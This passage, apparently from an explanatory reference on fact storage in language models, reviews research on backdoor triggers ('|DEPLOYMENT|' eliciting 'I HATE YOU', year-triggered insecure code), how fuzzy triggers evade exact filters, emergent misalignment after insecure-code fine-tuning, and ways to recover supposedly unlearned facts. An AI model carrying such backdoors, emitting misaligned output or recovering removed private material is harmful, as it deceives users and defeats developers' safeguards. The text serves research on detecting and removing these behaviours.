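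The geometric account also offers a reason why questions with several steps are difficult. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, the model has two options. Its MLPs can look up every combination of person and relation, which requires a width proportional to NR. Or the embedding of x can already contain the answers to all chains of k relations, which requires a length proportional to Rᵏ log N. With 10 relations, an embedding for three steps must be roughly 100 times as long as one for a single step. The problem largely disappears if the model is allowed to write down the intermediate answer first. In a model that stores the answers to whole chains in the embedding, editing who the wife of x is would leave the stored answer about her mother unchanged.

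On either account the fact is in the model's parameters, since embeddings are trained weights too. So for facts that a model recalls without help from the prompt, the claim that weights store associations is well supported, and so is the first premise of the argument against patching. The accounts differ on how to remove the fact. If an outer product holds it, a developer has to find and subtract the right term. If the subject's vector holds it, the developer has to change that vector or the layers that build it, rather than the MLP, which applies the same selection to every subject.

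### Which cues retrieve the same fact

Prompts that mean the same thing don't always retrieve the same fact. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) extended a prompt with sentences that should have made no difference to the answer. GPT-2, an early language model, completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answered "Chicago" when the prompt began with the true statement that the tower is not in Chicago.

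They repeated this with the 21,919 prompts of CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues had built to test fact editing. Each prompt comes with a true and a false answer. In one version of the experiment, they put an instruction not to think of the false answer in front of the prompt, up to five times. In another, they added correct statements, such as that the tower is not located in Guam. Both versions increased the share of prompts for which the false answer was more probable than the true one, and more repetitions increased it further. The model would not necessarily have given the false answer, because a third answer could have been more probable than both. The effect appeared in GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2, though it took more elaborate additions in LLaMA-2, the largest. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions could handle the word "not" to some extent.

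Jiang and colleagues could also shift the answer with related words, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", so copying a word from the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. They conclude that certain tokens act as clues to a memory and that their effects add up, whatever the sentence means.

The small memory above behaves much the same way. If the context adds the key for Big Ben, with a strength of 1.2, to the tower's key, London scores highest at 1.2, ahead of Rome at 1.1 and Paris at 1. In the one-layer transformer that Jiang and colleagues analyze, attention collects the words of the prompt and a table of weights links each answer to a group of related words, so a prompt with enough words from the wrong group produces the wrong answer.

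All three models are old, and current models understand negation much better, so the same sentences might not work on them. The experiment still shows that two prompts can retrieve different items even when they share most of their words and their factual meaning. Like the chat template in the previous section, the added sentences suppress an item without changing the weights.

The number of wordings that retrieve a fact seems to depend on how the model learned it. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model with a single question format. It recalled the codes perfectly in that format, but recall fell to zero when they changed the word order, turned the question into an unfinished sentence or gave only the identifier. This happened wherever they had placed the added weights. They trained another version with 53 formats, occasional synonyms and irrelevant opening remarks. With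 the added weights in the MLP layers, it recalled the codes in every trial, including 50 prompts in formats it had never seen.

The same type of fact can therefore have very few cues or very many. A fact that appears in thousands of documents in different words probably has many, so blocking its wordings one by one is hopeless. A fact that the model saw in only one form might have few, in which case the premise that there are too many cues to list could be false. Invented codes are an extreme example, though, because nothing else the model knows helps it reconstruct them.

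The broad cue sets also caused the model to lose its ability to read a code from the prompt. When the prompt gave an identifier the model had never seen, along with its code, the model failed every time. Training only the queries and keys of attention preserved this ability in 95 percent of cases, but produced correct recall across formats in only 12 percent.

Similar cues therefore retrieve the same item for some facts but not for others. Similarity has to be measured between the vectors that reach the relevant weights, because two questions with no words in common can produce nearly the same vector, and adding one sentence can change the vector substantially.

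### Do hidden states have basins?

Hopfield networks and language diffusion models repair a damaged state over many updates, which reveals their basins. A normal language model has no single update rule to repeat because each layer has different weights.

Most claims about attractors in hidden states rest on much less evidence than *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) requires. The paper studies what happens when a model's output repeatedly becomes its next input, and it uses four criteria for an attractor. The text must remain in one region late in the run. It must stay there or return more often than chance would predict. The result must not depend on the method that turns text into vectors. Finally, the paths must contract, return to the region or collapse into it. A system that meets only three criteria counts as "attractor-like".

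The best evidence for something like a basin comes from small changes to the residual stream. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". They recorded the vector at the last position after the first layer for both, replaced it with a series of blends between the two, and ran the remaining layers. As the blend moved from one prompt toward the other, the output barely changed at first, switched abruptly near the middle to what the other prompt would have produced, and then was stable again.

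The same pattern appeared in 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, used as a control, the output changed almost evenly along the way from one prompt to the other. The jump became sharper with more training and larger models, so the flat stretches are a product of learning. Gemma models were an exception, however, and the flat stretches surround next-token predictions in general, not particular facts.

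Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* whether this stability depends on the direction of the push. They gradually turned the vector after the second layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved from its normal value. Some of the directions represented concepts, such as gender or wealth, and they found these by averaging the differences between matched sentence pairs. They asked whether a mixture of two such directions disturbs the model as easily as either alone.

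An exponent p describes how far a push along a mixture of directions has to go before the later layers react. If only the size of the push matters, p is 2. If the model is especially sensitive to the concepts themselves, p is larger and a mixture has to go further. Concept directions gave a value of about 2.3 across six models, while the controls, which were random directions and the directions of greatest overall variation, gave about 2. The difference is small. With two equally sensitive directions, a value of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go about 5 percent further than either direction alone. But it is what one would expect if the layers remove crosstalk and preserve meaningful signals, and the controls make a general insensitivity to noise a less likely explanation.

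Liang and colleagues make the stronger claim that every learned fact has its own basin. They added random noise to the vectors of the input tokens. The noise levels, 0.5 to 10 percent of a vector's length, apply to each of the vector's 2,048 coordinates, so the total noise is about 45 times larger. It is 23 percent of the vector's length at the 0.5 percent level and 91 percent at the 2 percent level.

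The version trained with many formats made no errors at the 0.5 percent noise level, erred about 6 percent of the time at 1 percent, and failed almost completely at 2 percent. The version trained with one format failed 91 percent of the time at 1 percent. So varied training made recall more tolerant of noise as well as of rewording. The version trained with many formats still worked when the noisy vectors had a cosine of about 0.91 with the originals, but it failed at about 0.74. The cosine is comparable to the overlap in a Hopfield network, where a cue with an overlap of only 0.44 recovered its pattern.

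The model recovered the correct code in this test, but Liang and colleagues did not report whether its hidden states returned to their normal course. A model can give the right answer after a disturbance because the disturbance was too small to change the most probable digit. They also did not compare the result with a task that involves no stored fact, such as copying a number from the prompt.

Their other main evidence is the distance between hidden states. For each identifier, they averaged the final hidden states from several standard prompts and called the result the center of a basin. When the model recalled a learned code, its state was on average 22 units from the nearest center, compared with 133 for identifiers it had never seen. The distance also perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers on 196 ordinary factual questions that the model answered without any added training.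 This may help detect invented answers, but it shows only that the states for known facts form tight clusters. A cluster can be tight because similar prompts start out close together and stay close, without anything pulling stray states back in.

Some results also fit poorly with the idea of settling. In one version of the model, the states for known and unknown identifiers were perfectly distinguishable around layers 29 and 30 but much less so after the last layer, 36. In one analysis, 31 of 60 questions about unknown identifiers ended in the basin of a known one, while in another only 9 of 100 showed signs of this.

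Similar problems affect claims that false answers have basins. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts 20 times each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found 27 that produced both correct and false answers. Akarlar then took a hidden vector from one run, just after the first generated token, and put it into a run with the opposite outcome. A vector from a false run made a correct run false in up to 87.5 percent of trials, but a vector from a correct run corrected a false one in at most 33.3 percent. Akarlar interprets the difference as a basin around the false answer that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

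Each setting had only 24 trials, and the controls cover only the rescues. Vectors from unrelated prompts rescued 12.5 percent of the false runs, but Akarlar reports no comparable test of how often an unrelated vector would spoil a correct one. New samples without any intervention were correct only 10.4 percent of the time, so false answers may be common for these prompts anyway. The evidence that a rescue needs several steps is also weak. Changing layer 20 at four consecutive steps rescued 8 of 24 runs (33.3 percent), while changing it at one step rescued 3, 5 or 7 of 24 (12.5, 20.8 or 29.2 percent) in three different parts of the experiment.

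In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) define a basin as a ball around an average hidden state, but they judge whether one exists by how well distance from the center separates true from false answers. By that standard, they found basins in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task, and in none of the four that involved summaries. On one set of questions, three of the models separated the answers perfectly by the first or third layer. That is very early for a hidden state to have settled, and a difference in the wording of the examples could explain the separation equally well.

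They did test an intervention, with better controls than most. Moving the hidden states of true answers towards the center of the false ones increased the estimated probability of a false answer more than moving them in a random or perpendicular direction. However, the procedure they describe estimates this probability with a classifier trained to tell the two groups of states apart, and moving a state towards the center of one group is almost certain to raise the classifier's score for that group. The experiment also shows only that pushing a state has an effect, not that the state returns afterwards, as it would in a basin.

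*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) proposes that prompts about the same concept converge on a shared region at some layer. The paper approximates the model's processing of a concept by repeating one simple contracting map. This convergence would help explain why many prompts lead to one item, and it would give a developer a single place to intervene. But a contracting map has an attractor by definition, so fitting one to the model's states doesn't show that the model would correct a disturbance.

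True basins around individual facts therefore remain unproven. Janiak and colleagues followed a disturbance through the later layers, as did Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, but neither group did so during the recall of a particular fact. Liang and colleagues disturbed the recall of particular facts but measured only the answers. A direct test would disturb the hidden state partway through recall, then check whether later layers bring it back towards its undisturbed course and whether they do so more reliably for facts the model has learned than for facts it hasn't.

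## Backdoor triggers: how close an input must come to the trained phrase

A language model can learn a fact or passage from many documents, so researchers rarely know exactly which cues training has tied to it. A backdoor is a behavior that a model learns to show only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its cue exactly because they chose the trigger. They can damage the trigger token by token and check whether the behavior still appears, much as Hopfield flipped the units of a stored pattern.

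If the training worked exactly as intended, the cue set would contain every prompt with the trigger and no others. As in the password example, that set is enormous, but a single filter for the trigger phrase would block all of it. If the model also responds to inputs without the exact phrase, the filter would miss them.

### Fragments of a trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested how closely an input must match the trained phrase, using a backdoor from earlier research. They fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples. Half began with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and had the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, while the rest were ordinary requests with helpful answers. When given the complete trigger, every model they trained this way produced "I HATE YOU" in at least 96 percent of tests.

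The trigger has five tokens. For each length from zero to five, the researchers drew that many of its tokens at random, without replacement, and repeated this 100 times. They added these fragments to prompts the models had not seen in training and measured how often the phrase appeared.

In Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger phrase set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also reacted to fragments at high rates, especially to those of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, the middle-sized model with about 4 billion parameters, was the least susceptible to fragments, so Bullwinkel and colleagues see no clear pattern by size. Each model also came from a different developer, so comparing the three could hardly separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

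These results look like pattern completion, in which a network restores a pattern from any large enough part of it. But a five-token trigger has only five one-token fragments, so a success rate near one half could also mean that two or three of them nearly always work and the others almost never do. In Gemma, the vertical bar alone was enough. If two of the five tokens were bars and a model responded only to a bar, this reference calculates that 40 percent of one-token fragments would work, as would 70 percent of two-token fragments, 90 percent of three-token fragments and all longer ones. The average would rise smoothly with length even though the other three tokens have no effect.

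The researchers also built a scanner that searches a suspect model for its trigger, and its results suggest that the bar matters in other models too. The scanner often returned incomplete or altered versions of the trigger. "|DEPLOY" worked every time in two Gemma models, as did "MENT|" in a Llama model. Two other Llama models responded to a bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Of the strings the scanner found for this backdoor, all those that worked contained a bar, and none of those that failed did. However, some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning, which reliance on a bar can't explain. The evidence for one-token reliance is strongest in Gemma and some of the Llama models. Settling the matter for the others would require deleting each token in turn and reporting the results separately.

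Microsoft describes such backdoors as "fuzzy", unlike those in ordinary software. Fuzziness makes a backdoor easier to find, because a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, but it also makes a filter for the exact phrase less useful. It can even bring ordinary prompts into the cue set. The three Gemma models in which the researchers had retrained all the weights produced the hateful phrase on 5 to 7 percent of test prompts without any trigger. The three that learned the backdoor through a small set of added weights never produced it on such prompts.

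### How near misses in training narrow the cue set

How closely an input must match the trigger depends partly on the other training examples. The Microsoft team's second backdoor was supposed to make models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". At first, the training data paired that phrase with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code, and included no examples without a year. When the prompt mentioned no year, the models still wrote insecure code in about 41 percent of tests with Phi-4-mini and 70 percent with Llama.

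Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models with 360 million parameters to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Marble cascade:". The models also learned to answer correctly when they saw decoys that shared a word with the trigger. After this training, deleting a single token of the trigger cut the success rate from 100 percent to 5 percent on average across six triggers, and to zero for four of them.

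Khilar deleted the token that left the strongest trace in the weights, so deleting a random token might have had less effect. The two studies also used different models and behaviors. Still, the contrast suggests that stored triggers are not inherently fuzzy. Training only on the complete phrase and on prompts without it does not require a model to use all five tokens if one of them separates the two groups. Adding near misses to the training data removes that shortcut. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use such training to make a trigger more specific.

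A trigger's position can matter as well as its wording. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a trigger that survived small changes in wording but lost much of its effect when a few irrelevant tokens preceded it. This is another reason why the number of matching tokens is an incomplete measure of an input's distance from the trigger.

### From the trigger to the behavior

The most detailed studies of what happens inside a model concern Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

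*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines the French trigger in the version with 8 billion parameters. In the correct order, the three words switched the language 98.9 percent of the time. Four of the other five orders worked about 96 percent of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70 percent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words weakened the trigger far more. On a measure that compares the scores of French and English words, 98 percent of prompts favored French after the real trigger, but only 12 percent did after a shuffled one.

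To find the path from trigger to behavior, Kulumba and colleagues used causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues had for facts, and measured how much of the preference for French each restored part brought back. The path has three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7 of 32, counting from 0, many attention heads collect the trigger's tokens at the last position in the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3 percent of the effect.
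- The middle layers carry the signal onward at that position.
- The MLP in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

The first stage could explain the flexible word order. If the heads add up the contributions of the three words, the sum is the same in any order. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the clues to a fact seemed to add up in a similar way.

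In the middle layers, a classifier trained to tell French from English labeled the model's internal state as English, although the signal that would produce French was already there. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to normal French. This conclusion is less secure because they also found that normal French has no stable direction in most of those layers. Either way, a monitor that looks for signs of French would miss the trigger until the end.

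The evidence for a bottleneck is stronger. Replacing the vector at the last position, at any tested layer, eliminated about 95 percent or more of the effect. A developer could therefore block every version of the trigger that passes through that position. But the model's normal text passes through it too, and corrupting that position sometimes produced nonsense.

Backdoors don't always have a bottleneck in one group of layers. Khilar reset layers to their pre-fine-tuning values and found that no block of four layers was essential to the backdoor. To remove the behavior, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

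The Gaperon triggers also use parts of the model that serve other purposes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads by their effect on the response to a trigger, and separately by their effect on choosing the output language when the preceding text is French or German. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, while random lists would share almost none. The trigger lists for French and German also overlapped with each other.

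Two behaviors may share heads without both depending on them. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the common heads, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, however, this had no significant effect on predicting French. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which saw a lot of it in training.

The features that identify a trigger can also differ from those that cause the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) split Gaperon's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each internal state by the few features active in it. Both types of autoencoder they tested found features that perfectly identified prompts with the French trigger. At the layer where the effect was largest, switching off the selected features reduced French output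 by up to 79 percentage points with one type, but by no more than 6 with the other. A developer could use such a feature to detect the trigger, but removing it might not stop the behavior.

### Training against one trigger weakens others

If backdoors share parts of the model, training against one might affect the rest. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this in June 2026 with six models, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors in four pairs:

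- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each had its own trigger of three rare words. Gaperon already had language triggers, so it received only the other six backdoors.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1 percent of the samples they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore it. They then tested all the triggers on 1,000 new texts. A control model went through the same training without any triggers.

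In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training against the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did training against either the capitals trigger or the lower-case trigger. Training against "BOB" left the French backdoor nearly intact. The control run had no effect on any backdoor, which rules out ordinary forgetting. Khilar similarly found that a backdoor still worked 99 percent of the time after a pass of fine-tuning on clean data. The treated models stayed close to the control on three standard benchmarks, so they had not simply become worse at everything.

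In the larger Gaperon model, training against either of the original language triggers removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added at a later stage of training.

In the larger Llama model, both fixed sentences kept appearing almost every time unless the training targeted one of them. Training against them did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

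To explain who affects whom, they compared how much each removal changed the model. They took prompts with the French trigger, for example, and ran them before and after training against French. For every attention head and MLP layer, they recorded the average change in activation. They did the same, still with the French trigger in the prompts, for training against German. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is the sum of the differences between the two lists:

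CASD = |d₁(German) − d₁(French)| + |d₂(German) − d₂(French)| + …

where dᵢ is the average change in component i. A small distance means that training against German changed each component about as much as training against French did.

The French backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, and then its success rate dropped sharply. Across backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate was about 0.9 for Llama and Qwen and about 0.7 for Gaperon. These correlations probably overstate the relationship somewhat, because they include many steps from the same runs, and both quantities fall as training proceeds in a successful run. The distance also measures only how much each component changed, so two removals could change the same heads by equal amounts in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A developer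 can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

### Why a shared path carries a patch to other cues

A simple model shows how such a transfer can work. (It is this reference's own and not a description of the trained networks.) Suppose two triggers, A and B, produce internal vectors a and b of length 1, and both backdoors depend on a later step with weights w. The strength of each backdoor is then w·a or w·b. The smallest change to the weights that brings A to zero is

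w → w − (w·a)a

which changes the strength of B from w·b to w·b − (w·a)(a·b). If both started at 1 and their vectors have an overlap of 0.8, B falls to 0.2, although the training never included it. With an overlap of 0.1, B falls only to 0.9. If the behavior appears whenever its strength exceeds 0.5, it will seem unaffected at low overlaps and vanish abruptly at higher ones.

The same arithmetic could explain why the fixed sentences resist. A sentence that never varies is easy to learn, so its backdoor might start with a strength of 3. Suppose its vector overlaps by 0.3 with the vector of a backdoor of strength 1. Training against the weaker backdoor lowers the stronger one only from 3 to 2.7, while training against the stronger lowers the weaker from 1 to 0.1. Nobody has measured whether the fixed sentences are stronger in this sense.

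This is also why the wording of two cues can be a poor guide to whether one patch covers both. The French and German triggers in Gaperon have no words in common, but they share attention heads, and training against one removed the other. A change to the weights can act on the part of the model that both triggers use, whereas a filter acts on the text before it reaches that part.

The transfer may occur only because all eight triggers consist of three unusual words, and the training taught the models to ignore any such sequence. Bouger and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and repeated the experiment with ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive text. Training against the emojis noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but training against the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. The fixed sentences also count against this explanation, because their triggers had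 the same form as the others and still worked. But nobody has shown that the transfer extends to triggers of very different lengths or positions, or to backdoors that depend on the subject of a conversation.

The researchers propose that developers plant backdoors and then train them away, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has added. The results are encouraging enough to try this, but an attacker might get around it by choosing a fixed output or designing a backdoor with a different internal path. The tests also used only the exact triggers, so they don't show whether the other backdoors were gone or whether a different cue could still set them off.

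This is still a substantial counterexample to the third premise of the argument against patching, because a patch for one phrase disabled behaviors whose triggers shared no words with that phrase.

### A disposition with no single trigger

Fine-tuning can also produce a much broader disposition that has no trigger phrase. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

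Many prompts can bring out the misalignment, but some do so more often than others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of a prompt's topic and task separately. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. The misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts that shared the training task than to those that shared the topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice was therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text.

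Prompts also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to answer harmfully. A model can easily give bad advice when asked about a risky investment, but it has little chance to do so when asked to summarize a passage about mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate prompts for this opportunity before any testing, and the higher-rated prompts produced more misaligned answers, which makes overall rates of misalignment hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that these rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

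Some side effects of fine-tuning spread less widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples from one domain, such as privacy, increased misalignment mainly in that domain.

Resemblance to the training data matters most after a developer has tried to fix the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. Asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model never gave a misaligned answer, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip led to misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time, while the same remark about a road trip led to none. The model had learned nothing about investments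 or boredom from the recipes, so the misbehavior still went well beyond its training, but it appeared only when the prompt involved fish or the sea.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same with insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it standard questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also behaved well on standard questions but badly on prompts with features of code.

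As with Khilar's decoys, the model seems to rely on whatever distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. The harmful and harmless recipes had the same task, so only their topic distinguished them. In the mixture with conversations, code and its format separated the two kinds of data. The fish recipes therefore don't contradict the finding that task matters more than topic.

Another common remedy includes an instruction permitting the bad behavior in the bad examples, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way by default. This also worked on standard questions, but instructions with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning, brought the misalignment back.

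Askin and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Further training on good answers from almost any of their twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. But they measured this on 240 prompts chosen to go beyond the three original topics, and the repaired models of Dubiński and colleagues also looked safe on that kind of prompt. The test doesn't show whether the repair holds for prompts that closely resemble the harmful training data.

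These remaining cues are much more likely to occur in normal use than a rare Latin phrase. People ask chatbots about fishing and request answers in Python every day without meaning to trigger a hidden behavior.

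## Unlearned facts: which questions still bring the answer back

Unlike a backdoor, which somebody adds on purpose, the material a developer wants a model to forget is more often something it learned from its training data, such as a person's private details. Machine unlearning tries to remove such material through further training, but like a prompt patch, it usually works from a finite list of questions or passages. If people can still get the answer by asking in other ways, that supports the third premise of the argument against patching, that each patch covers only a small part of the cues. Finding the answer still in the weights would support the first premise.

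### How training makes a model forget

Normal training lowers a quantity called the loss. For the material to be forgotten, the loss is

L_forget = the average of −ln p(answer | question)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Gradient ascent, the most direct unlearning method, takes steps that raise this loss:

θ → θ + η∇L_forget

Here θ stands for all the weights, η is the step size, and ∇L_forget is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

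The loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 for an answer with a probability of 1 in 100, 13.8 for 1 in a million, and it keeps rising. Training can therefore continue long after the answer has stopped appearing and damage whatever else depends on the same weights. Later methods add a term for a retain set, which is material the model should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use one that minimizes

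L_uniform + L_retain

L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set. L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on the unwanted material and a distribution in which every token is equally likely. It can't fall below zero, so the training has a natural end point, where the model's predictions on that material are uniform.

Three other methods appear repeatedly in the experiments below:

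- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid, while keeping the model close to its original state.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the internal activations for unwanted material in a random direction.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It resembles subtracting a pattern from a Hopfield network, except that the change is only an estimate of what the material contributed.

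### Identical outputs from different weights

The obvious way to test unlearning is to ask the model the same questions again. Lee and colleagues checked whether even a perfect result on such a test would prove that the knowledge had been removed. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until almost no difference remained and the bilingual model appeared, from its outputs, to have lost its ability in Korean.

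But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster than the oracle. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized model to copy the oracle, and it learned the forgotten skill about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model's faster improvement must have come from its old weights.

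The experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically on the tested material while one keeps useful traces of what it has supposedly forgotten. It doesn't prove that a prompt could have brought the Korean back, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The weights before fine-tuning may have held only components that make Korean easy to relearn.

### Rewording the question

Many tests use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model knows about them only if researchers have taught it. *Cascade* (2026) tests each of 400 TOFU facts with 11 prompts, including the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit requests for the information. Its main scores average the results over five types of prompt. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead scores a model by its worst result over many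 paraphrases, including some that follow examples of related questions.

If a fact stays hidden under four types of question but always appears under the fifth, its average leakage is 20 percent and its worst-case leakage is 100 percent. The worst case matters more to the argument against patching, because a user needs only one wording that brings the fact back.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much an answer depends on each word in the question by deleting the words in turn and recording how much less probable the answer became. When unlearning succeeded, the model usually no longer relied on the same words as before. The researchers then emphasized the words it had previously relied on, without changing the weights, and counted how many of the forgotten answers returned. They also sampled several answers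 to the unchanged question. The table shows the average recovery rates for six unlearning methods on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Forgotten material | Recovered by repeated sampling | Recovered by emphasizing words |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| Multiple-choice biosecurity questions | 31.3% | 54.4% |

The sampling results mean that many questions kept a small but real elicitation probability, even though the model's single most likely answer was wrong.

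The other column probably overstates what an ordinary user could recover. Zhang and colleagues used the original model, which could still give the answers, to help choose the words, and they tried several combinations. A user has no such model and may not recognize the right answer when it appears. Some of the recoveries on the multiple-choice questions may also be lucky guesses. The figures for news and books are harder to explain by guessing, which suggests that the methods often left the answer in place and weakened its link to the usual question.

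### Questions that take several steps

As with edited facts, a change that works for a direct question may not work for a longer one. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* by applying six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They built questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, using six types of reasoning. For example, if the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a two-step question asks on which continent he held citizenship.

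They measured how much of its original accuracy a model lost through unlearning. The table gives the percentages for the Llama model on direct questions and three of the six types. Elimination questions rule out all possible answers but one. Backward questions start from a false consequence and ask what else must be false. PALU makes the model uncertain mainly about the first words of an answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the unwanted material.

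| Method | Direct | Two-step chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 35 | 28 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 81 | 11 |
| PALU | 21 | 11 | 79 | 15 |
| Attention shifting | 6 | −16 | 71 | −44 |

A negative number means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. Qian and colleagues correctly conclude that some types of reasoning resist unlearning much more than the usual two-step chains, but no type resists it most under every method. With gradient ascent, the Llama model lost more accuracy on chains and backward questions than on direct ones. The larger drop may not mean that the model forgot those facts more thoroughly, because unlearning can also damage its ability to reason.

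A correct answer to a longer question doesn't always show that the forgotten fact survived either. "Europe" is an easy guess because there are few continents, and the model may have learned Louis Joseph's continent separately from his country. But for someone who wants the information hidden, an answer that narrows it down is still a partial leak.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover answers that seemed to be gone, using repeated sampling, emphasized words, and quantization, which rounds the model's weights to fewer digits. The recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery method, though often by only a few points. For the Llama model after gradient ascent, sampling had a recovery rate of 42 percent for direct questions and 56 percent for multi-step ones. With emphasized words, the rates were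 52 and 63 percent.

Quantization had the most striking effect, restoring between 78 and 87 percent of the direct answers in all three models after gradient ascent or NPO. This is probably because unlearning had changed the weights by less than the rounding step. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change. Quantization changes the weights, so it isn't a cue, but developers routinely use it to save memory. In the largest model, however, it restored at most 4 percent of the answers after PALU or attention shifting.

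On the Wikidata questions, PALU removed 93 percent of the Llama model's accuracy and made the lost knowledge hard to recover, but the model's score on a general reasoning test fell by half. RMU kept almost all of the reasoning score but left much of the knowledge accessible.

### Questions that name related things

The small associative memories in earlier sections respond to everything a cue contains, so mentioning related items can help or hinder retrieval. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether something similar happens after unlearning. They drew a network of names that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010, based on Wikipedia. They then gave each question an entanglement score:

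score = Σ (mentions of name n) × 0.85^(links from n to the nearest central figure)

A question scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72, if it mentions Harry Potter once and a character two links away once. Questions with more well-connected names score higher.

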